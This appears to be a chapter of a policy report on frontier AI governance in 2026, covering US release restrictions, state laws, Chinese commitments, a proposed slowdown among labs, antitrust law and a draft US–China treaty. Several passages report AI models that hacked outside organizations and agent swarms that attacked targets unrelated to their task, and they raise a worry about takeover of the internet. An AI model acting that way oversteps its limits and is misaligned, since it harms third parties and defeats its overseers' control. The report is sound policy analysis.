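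While Anthropic's models were still restricted, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". The administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, after the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

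These episodes explain why the Center for American Progress calls the voluntary framework "de facto licensing". A developer can refuse to take part, but it has now seen how the Commerce Department may respond.

### The state laws

Three states have passed laws that apply to frontier developers, and their demands are public.

- *California's SB 53* has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to a summary by Center Forward (2026).
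- *New York's RAISE Act* imposes very similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- *Illinois's SB 315*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, adds an annual audit by an independent third party. Its whistleblower protections and its requirement to file disclosures with the state begin in January 2027. The audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

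The Illinois audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that needs an audit. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

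Even so, the three laws reach well beyond their states. Lawmakers say the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), and a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard.

Congress could still override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would do so for three years. If Congress passed it soon and it covered the Illinois law, the first audits under that law would have to wait. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block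 unsafe models. That would come much closer to the legal power Anthropic asked for in June.

### What Chinese developers have promised and what they must do

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for security. The commitments also cover data, critical infrastructure and open-source projects.

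The Chinese commitments were officially a domestic initiative, but their wording suggests foreign influence. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares them with the commitments that 16 companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign in Seoul. Some of the language is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. If so, an international document shaped Chinese self-regulation without a bargain between governments.

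The Chinese companies' commitments left out the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to set thresholds of unacceptable risk and say what they would do if a model reached them. Singer suggests that such thresholds may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI.

Although the Chinese safety commitments are voluntary, state backing gives them added weight. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance guided by that ministry led the work on them. A pledge that grew out of the same alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 later became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the safety commitments could become law in the same way.

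China's binding rules on generative AI initially addressed a different concern, the content that models might produce for the public. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The 2023 rules exempt research and development of systems that a company does not offer to the public.

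MacCarthy thinks this system of pre-release review could easily be adapted to other dangers. In July 2026 he wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users, partly because it feared the United States would use them to attack Chinese networks. But Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights that month, so any such requirement either had not taken effect or did not cover what was then China's leading model.

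### Tegmark's argument from self-interest

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks the United States and China each have reason to forbid uncontrollable AGI at home, whatever the other does. The American government would lose power if an American company built a system nobody could control, and the Chinese Communist Party faces the same risk from Chinese companies. Once both had acted at home, they would share an interest in stopping everyone else and would coordinate to do so. Tegmark says this hasn't happened because leaders do not yet understand the danger, and he blames a well-funded campaign to persuade them that control is likely to be solved in time.

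A natural objection is that each country would stop only if it could confirm that the other had stopped too, which is harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. But a leader who expected AGI to end his rule would gain nothing from building it just because a rival was. Whether the objection holds depends on how likely leaders think disaster is.

Suppose a government values dominating AI alone at 100, equality with its rival at 80, domination by the rival at 40 and loss of control at 0. Let *q* be the chance that any one country's project escapes control. If the rival holds back, building alone is worth 100(1 − *q*) and holding back is worth 80, so the government should also hold back if *q* is above 20 percent. If the rival builds, holding back is worth 40(1 − *q*) and building too is worth 80(1 − *q*)², since both projects must stay under control. Holding back is then better only if *q* is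 above 50 percent.

Above 50 percent, Tegmark is right and neither government needs a treaty to restrain itself. Between 20 and 50 percent, each would stop if it trusted the other to stop, so verification matters a lot. Below 20 percent, each would build regardless of what the other did, although both would be better off under a ban that applied to both.

The possibility that AGI is controllable either by everyone or by no one weakens Tegmark's case. The calculation treats the two projects as separate gambles, but if they would succeed or fail together, a second project adds no danger. A government whose rival is already building then has no selfish reason to hold back unless it is certain of disaster. Restraint at home could still last if each side expected it of the other, but it would then depend on what the other side did.

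In 2026 the United States restricted its own companies' models without a treaty and under a president who dislikes regulation, which supports Tegmark on one point. But officials acted mostly out of fear that hostile users would get hold of the models, which is not the kind of self-interest he describes. MacCarthy thinks suspicion of China was part of the reason. A government with that fear wants to keep a powerful model away from foreigners but may be glad to have it at home. The June order directs agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities use covered models to defend themselves.

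Self-interest may also lead Beijing not to restrict its own labs. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American lab rushing out a model under commercial pressure. Restricting Chinese labs would not reduce that danger, but fear of it would give Beijing a reason to want American rules, and perhaps to bargain for them.

### "But China"

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls on Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automating AI research. The usual objection to American rules is that they hold back American companies while Chinese ones carry on, and the paper accepts that this could happen without an international agreement. It also expects that publishing industry-wide technical measures would reveal little, because the leading labs in both countries probably know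 them already.

The objection rests on two claims, that a rule would shrink the American lead and that a smaller lead would do more harm than the rule prevents. The first claim is weak for most current rules, because they apply to release or paperwork and do not restrict training. If the government used its full 30 days on every new model, customers would get each model up to a month later, but the developer could train the next one in the meantime, so the delay would not grow from one model to the next. A lead of eight months, CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, would look like seven to customers, and the gap between the labs' best internal models would not change.

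Delays do hurt developers indirectly. A company that can't sell its best model loses revenue it could have spent on computing power, and some of its customers may switch to a Chinese model that is exempt from review. But Chinese labs can't easily distil an unreleased model, so delays also slow them down to the extent that they depend on copying.

The rules apply at release, which weakens the "but China" objection but also limits what they can do for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organizations. Both paused training and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. A review before release would have come too late to prevent these incidents. A federal bill introduced that month, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those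 involving internal use, and to send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks. Fist and colleagues support such reporting, though reporting alone would not stop a training run.

Export controls might come closer. The June directive applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order on an unreleased model could take much of a lab's research staff off the project. But this would be a crude way to slow development, and American citizens could keep working on the model.

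### Two systems as the base of an agreement

Beijing has demanded that Washington first prove its rules work on its own companies, and Washington can now point to several. It is unclear whether these could form the American half of an agreement, because the two countries' rules cover different models, call for different disclosures and rely on different people to check compliance.

| Rules | Models covered | What outsiders can see | Who checks |
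|---|---|---|---|
| American federal framework | Closed American models above a classified cyber threshold | Only what officials and companies choose to reveal | Federal agencies |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Models trained with very large amounts of computing power | Developers' published safety disclosures | State authorities, plus independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Chinese safety commitments | The 17 signatories' models | The text of the promises and what companies disclose | Mainly the companies themselves |
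| Chinese registration rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Lists of registered services | Chinese regulators |

The federal framework is the strongest American instrument but the least suitable for a treaty. Washington can hardly ask Beijing to adopt a threshold that Washington keeps classified, and a president can revoke an executive order at will. The state laws and the Chinese commitments have more in common, since both ask developers to assess dangers and disclose some information about them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation.

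Chinese experts may suspect that American safety rules serve commercial interests. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, argues that the mandatory testing Amodei wants would cost Anthropic little while burdening smaller companies and open-source developers. This argument has some merit, although a rule can benefit a company and still be sensible. A shared standard would be easier to accept if Anthropic did not write it.

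MacCarthy proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorized auditors would then test every model, including open Chinese ones, before release. To enforce this, the United States could forbid cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models without a certificate. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one. This would give the two countries shared definitions.

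Verifying a limit on training is much harder. Fist and colleagues want technology that would let each country check how the other uses its AI chips without seeing its secrets. None of this technology is mature, and by some optimistic estimates barely 50 people in the world work on it.

Released models are easier to check when their weights are open, which at present mostly helps the United States check Chinese models. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without Beijing's help because anyone can download it. Chinese officials cannot do the same with Fable or GPT-5.6, whose weights are secret and whose makers officially bar Chinese users. If Beijing closes its most capable models, as MacCarthy expects, it will gain more control over its developers, but Washington will find it harder to see what they have built.

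## The American labs' call for a slowdown, July to December 2026

The American rules of mid-2026 dealt mostly with how companies released models and what they disclosed, and left the speed of development to the companies. That summer, people inside the companies began asking for a way to control that speed, and in September their chief executives joined them. Rivals agreed in public that frontier AI development should slow down, while their government had no such agreement with Beijing. This is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of having American companies coordinate before the two governments agree.

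### What the July statement asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies building frontier models published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed. The statement followed several incidents in which AI models being tested had broken into outside organizations' computer systems.

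The signers asked the American government to "support an international effort" to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, or propose a pact among American labs. The full text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone. The statement as written therefore fits the view that domestic and international coordination can proceed at the same time better than the view that American companies must coordinate first.

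Support was uneven. According to a count that thezvi quotes, which uses LinkedIn for staff numbers, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's. The share was higher among senior people. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceXAI was missing, and a slowdown that leaves out one frontier developer gives that developer a chance to catch up.

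Employees can't commit their employers, but Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. OpenAI's endorsement was cautious, saying only that the company expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future" and offering to contribute to work led by the American government. Both companies had already floated a slowdown that would include Chinese rivals, as The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported in June. OpenAI suggested a multilateral body that could "slow frontier development if necessary".

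The signers disagreed on who should move first. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, preferred that the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with stronger transparency at home, but thought the country should also begin building the capacity for verifiable international coordination, because transparency would not solve an international race. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

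Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the statement's signers, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". thezvi answered that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Both are probably right, so the long list of names is good evidence that the signers are worried but poor evidence that they are willing to slow down.

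### The statements of 12 September

The companies' positions hardened over the next six weeks. By 2 September Anthropic had paused some training after its models' intrusions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A week later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. He wrote that OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted.

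On the morning of 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that, in one of the summer's incidents, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wrote that pacing meant companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had, but that it did not mean halting training.

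His plan has three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected some of this to need government support for legal reasons.
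3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with attention to verification.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down. Amodei added that the steps need not come strictly in order.

The other three leaders replied in short posts, which Berkowitz quotes. Musk needed an hour, and Hassabis, the last of the three, took nine.

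| Company | What its leader wrote | New promise that day | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The three-step plan | To admit embedded evaluators | A separate step, which governments can begin at any time |
| SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None reported | Not mentioned in the quoted post |
| OpenAI | Agreement that "we need to pace the frontier" | No stock-market listing in 2026 | Not mentioned in the quoted post |
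| Google | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | None reported | Not mentioned in the quoted post |

Musk's post was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of the earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman made the most expensive promise, which was to put off selling shares in OpenAI. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. The delay would not prevent OpenAI from training models as fast as before.

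Nobody made Chinese participation a condition of starting the slowdown. This was a change for both Anthropic and Hassabis. In June, Anthropic had wanted any slowdown to include labs in several countries. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called that idea an extremely complex process of arms control. Hassabis had said at Davos that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed.

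### China as a limit on the slowdown

Amodei wrote in the September essay that American companies could slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian regimes. If they slowed by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would overtake them.

The earlier formula for how long a lead lasts gives his limit exactly. If Chinese labs continue at full speed and American labs slow to a fraction *s* of full speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months. In each of those months, the American labs fall a further 1 − *s* months behind where they would otherwise have been, so the total delay is *L* months, whatever reduced speed they choose. A six-month lead therefore allows six months of delay, whether the labs stop completely for six months or run at half speed for twelve.

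Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. If a delay can last only as long as the American lead over China, this would take a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same range Anthropic hopes to reach with tighter chip controls. Estimates of the existing lead range from two or three months to eight. If part of China's progress depends on American progress, a lead of *L* months allows a longer delay of *L*/*h* months, where *h* is the share of Chinese progress that is homegrown. An eight-month lead would then allow a year's delay if *h* is at most two-thirds, and a four-month lead would allow it if *h* is at most a third.

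This is a problem for another of Amodei's claims, that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing the American lead. The lead stays intact only if Chinese labs slow down as much as American ones, whether because they have agreed to, lack chips or have less to copy. So his second step can start without his third, but it can't achieve what he wants unless something also slows China.

### Replies from Washington and elsewhere

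President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the next day. David Sacks, until recently his AI czar, spent much of 12 September spreading the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down anyway, without waiting for the government, while offering them nothing in return. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted product liability, rather than any system of official approval, to keep AI companies in check.

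The companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase uses "moat" in the business sense of something that protects an incumbent from competitors.

This suspicion extends beyond the administration. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that holds everyone in place. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the terms, but it doesn't make Amodei's worry insincere, and it can't explain why Musk, whose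 models were behind, agreed with him.

The lead lawmakers behind the state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework. A former White House official dared the companies to slow down without a pact, and the federal administration would not protect them if they made one.

### Why a joint slowdown is legally dangerous

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements. Any lab may slow down by itself, for any reason, and several labs may slow down at the same time if each has made its own decision. They may not agree to slow down, and an agreement need not be written or even spoken. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain had sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the demands with each other, but the Supreme Court still found a conspiracy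 because each had gone along with the plan knowing that the others had been asked to join.

If there is an agreement, a court has to decide how to judge it. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal *per se*, meaning in themselves. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants may not argue that it did some good. Limits on output are treated this way because they have the same effect as fixing prices. If every bakery in a town agrees to bake less bread, the price of bread rises even if the bakers never discuss it.

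Other agreements come under the *rule of reason*, under which the court weighs their effects on competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have got the same benefit in a less restrictive way. Defendants win far more often under this rule.

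A joint slowdown of AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. The labs would still sell as much access to their existing models as customers wanted, but they would limit improvement. American antitrust enforcers have treated that as an offence before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers and their trade association for conspiring to delay the development of pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled the same year by accepting a court order against such cooperation. The labs' agreement would take a similar form, though it would delay a danger rather than a safety measure.

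The labs' lawyers would answer that courts reserve per se treatment for arrangements they know well, and no court has ruled on a joint safety pause. That argument would be stronger for a common test that every model must pass before release than for a limit on the speed of research. But getting to the rule of reason wouldn't be enough, because only benefits to competition count there, and the Supreme Court refused in the engineers' case to weigh public safety against competition. The labs would have to argue that customers get a better product when models don't break into other people's computers. This is true, and it is a good defence of shared tests but a rather strained defence of slower research.

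Government involvement can protect competitors from antitrust liability, but only in certain forms. Companies may lobby together, even for a law that would restrain trade, so the July statement and Amodei's calls for legislation carry little risk. Informal approval from officials does not protect competitors. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Court held that even tacit approval from those officials would not have given the companies immunity. A letter from state legislators does not give immunity either, because a state can shield competitors only through a clear policy that it actively supervises.

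The Justice Department could promise not to prosecute, but customers could still sue, so the companies need a statute for real protection. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption, or it could order every developer to slow down, which would make an agreement among them unnecessary. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may offer a route that doesn't need Congress. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives those who follow the procedure a defence against antitrust suits. But the act is mainly about expanding production, so it would be an awkward basis for a pact to restrict it, and the president would have to want the pact.

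How much protection the labs need depends on what they plan to discuss. Amodei's essay mentioned a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, far short of the broad exemption that Law360 describes. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. They have a point about talks, since labs that share incident reports or testing methods run a modest risk and can reduce it by not discussing prices, products or release dates. But the second step in Amodei's essay includes limits on the rate of progress, and an agreement on those would not be safe however the labs arranged their meetings.

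Embedded evaluators seem to offer a way around the problem, as long as they check each company only against its own promises. If each lab separately admitted the same evaluator, the evaluator could confirm that all of them were being careful without the labs having to talk to each other. This resembles the shared auditor that Felstead considered easier to defend than a formal agreement. But if the evaluator told each lab how fast the others were going so that they could match their pace, a court could treat it like the cinema chain in *Interstate Circuit*, the hub through which competitors made their deal.

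### The lawsuit

Six days later, on 18 September, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, as Stan (2026) describes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They want an injunction and triple damages. They say the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

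The plaintiffs rely on what the executives said in public, not on leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' posts were the acceptance, so the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei wrote that some conversations would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation, and the next day Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs say these statements show that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead despite their own legal caution.

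The plaintiffs' case is weakest on what the companies allegedly agreed to do. "Dario is right" does not specify a speed, a date or a product. The essay's only firm commitment, to let evaluators in, was Anthropic's alone. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got a worse model than they would otherwise have had, which is hard when nobody can say what that model would have been. The companies' best defence is that they never agreed to slow down by any particular amount, but this would be awkward for their executives, who had just told the public that they must slow down.

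Lehane's remark may give the labs more trouble than the posts because it refers to several weeks of joint work, which is more than an exchange of opinions. Even a weak suit burdens the labs, since the plaintiffs can demand the records if the case gets past its early stages. Each new step towards a real agreement, such as setting a number, a timetable or a penalty, would supply the evidence that the case now lacks.

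### The White House accord

The first document that the companies signed together was the president's. On 29 September Trump brought industry leaders to the White House to sign an Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it calls for:

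- controls inside the company that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

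The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and none depends on China. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

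The accord has some value for a later slowdown. It covers Meta and xAI, which a pact between Amodei and Hassabis would have missed, and every signatory accepts outside checks in principle. But an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access to its training. And although the president has asked competitors to meet and set standards, *Socony-Vacuum* suggests that his approval would not protect them from antitrust liability if they used the meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI.

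### What had changed by December

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He compared such evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' authority, because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic's evaluators are there under a voluntary commitment.

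The new essay mostly outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had taken what Amodei called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Amodei had also moved from putting coordination among companies first towards putting national rules first. In September he had made coordination among companies a separate step. By November he described that step as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and put most of his effort into legislation.

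His position on China had also become firmer. The third step was now for the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. He also called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. The United States would thus be asking Beijing to cooperate on safety without offering any prospect of getting the chips, which makes an agreement to slow down harder for Beijing to accept.

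None of this had produced a pact to limit speed or a federal law. It is harder to say whether anyone had slowed down, because the companies never chose a measure. They could have measured the months between models, the computing power used for training or the share of research left to AI, and each would have given a different answer. Berkowitz had written in September that it remained to be seen whether the companies would agree on what "slow" meant. In November, Amodei wrote that "now everything is happening faster".

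The companies' commercial plans did not suggest a slowdown either. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more capable and independent. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, although Altman repeated that a public listing would have to wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity.

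### What held the companies back

China mattered mainly because it gave opponents in Washington a reason to refuse help. It was not the immediate obstacle to a slowdown. None of the four leaders made Chinese participation a condition for starting, and a joint delay of two months would have fit within even the lowest estimate of the American lead. The companies did not get far enough to find out whether Amodei's limit was real.

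Antitrust law explains why there was no pact, but it did not stop any company from slowing down alone, publishing a measure of its own speed or admitting evaluators on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had both temporarily paused training when their own models misbehaved, without needing an antitrust waiver.

That leaves the companies' interests and Washington, which are hard to separate. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and investors to the others, however sincere its chief executive is. In a wide middle range of the two-firm game described earlier, both firms prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would cheat on an informal one. The labs' situation in the autumn of 2026 looks a lot like that. All four leaders endorsed slowing down, but none gave a figure for how much their own company would slow. Firms in that position need binding limits, and the administration declined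 either to impose them by law or to let the companies set them by contract.

The accord supports this reading. Before 29 September, only Anthropic had promised to let embedded evaluators in. All the large developers accepted some form of outside check within a day of the president calling the companies together. Nobody in government asked them to limit their speed, which would have burdened them far more, and they might have refused.

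The episode is therefore a weaker test of whether companies must coordinate first than it appeared on 12 September. The July signers had asked for an international effort led by Washington, and Amodei's plan needed government support from its second step on. Almost no one except Schulman wanted the companies to work out the mechanism by themselves. If Congress enacted a speed limit like the one Amodei proposed in November, the domestic obstacle would be gone, and his own limit on a slowdown, the size of the American lead over China, would begin to matter. If that lead is eight months or less and China does not slow down, American labs would use it up before gaining the year he wanted.

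## Treaty first: draft agreements that begin with Washington and Beijing

American labs can slow down alone only until their lead over Chinese labs runs out. A treaty under which both countries stopped together would remove that limit. The most detailed proposal for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary, and is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) until people know how to do it safely, which might take decades.

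### Members and outsiders

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would run the daily checks, and either country could veto its decisions. Other powers might later join the council, and as many countries as possible would join the treaty.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. So their plan starts with the two governments but has to include others.

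Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. The same measures would apply to members that broke the rules or left the treaty. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. An American president would therefore have to persuade the Senate to accept that China might legitimately attack data centres in the United States.

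Taiwan is a special problem because its chip maker TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and Beijing doesn't recognise its government. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement from nuclear weapons control. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

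### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer carries out.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
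| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs smaller than some that developers have already completed. Training DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model like it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computation instead.

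To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The threshold is 16 because a small unregistered owner with that many H100s could train a harmless model, using 10²² FLOP, in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the scale of a banned model.

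Limits on computation weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP could match one that takes 10²⁴ today. A later post by MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suggests the fall may be much faster. At a factor of 60 each year, the same reduction would take less than 14 months.

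The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered small clusters. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview them and keep track of where they work.

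### What the draft needs at home

| When | What each government needs |
|---|---|
| In the early stages, before any limits | Enough knowledge of its data centres and largest training runs to tell the other side about them |
| When the treaty takes effect | A legal ban on training above the limits, and the means to stop a run |
| Within 120 days | A complete register of clusters above 16 H100s, all of them in declared facilities |
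| From then on | Foreign inspectors in private data centres, an agency that can punish banned research, and protection for whistleblowers |

This is far more control than either government has now. But the companies would not need to agree among themselves, and the two governments could sign before either passed a law. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed the law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention after the United States had ratified it.

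The deadline of 120 days is probably too short for a government that has not prepared. Illinois gave AI developers about 18 months to prepare for their first audits, a much simpler task. Washington would also have to compensate owners if it seized their chips. And the courts have never settled whether the government can declare privately produced research secret from the moment it exists, as American law does for nuclear weapons. A president who signed the treaty before securing the necessary legal powers might be unable to carry it out, which Putnam called involuntary defection. Negotiators could reduce this risk by leaving a long gap between signing the treaty and putting it into effect.

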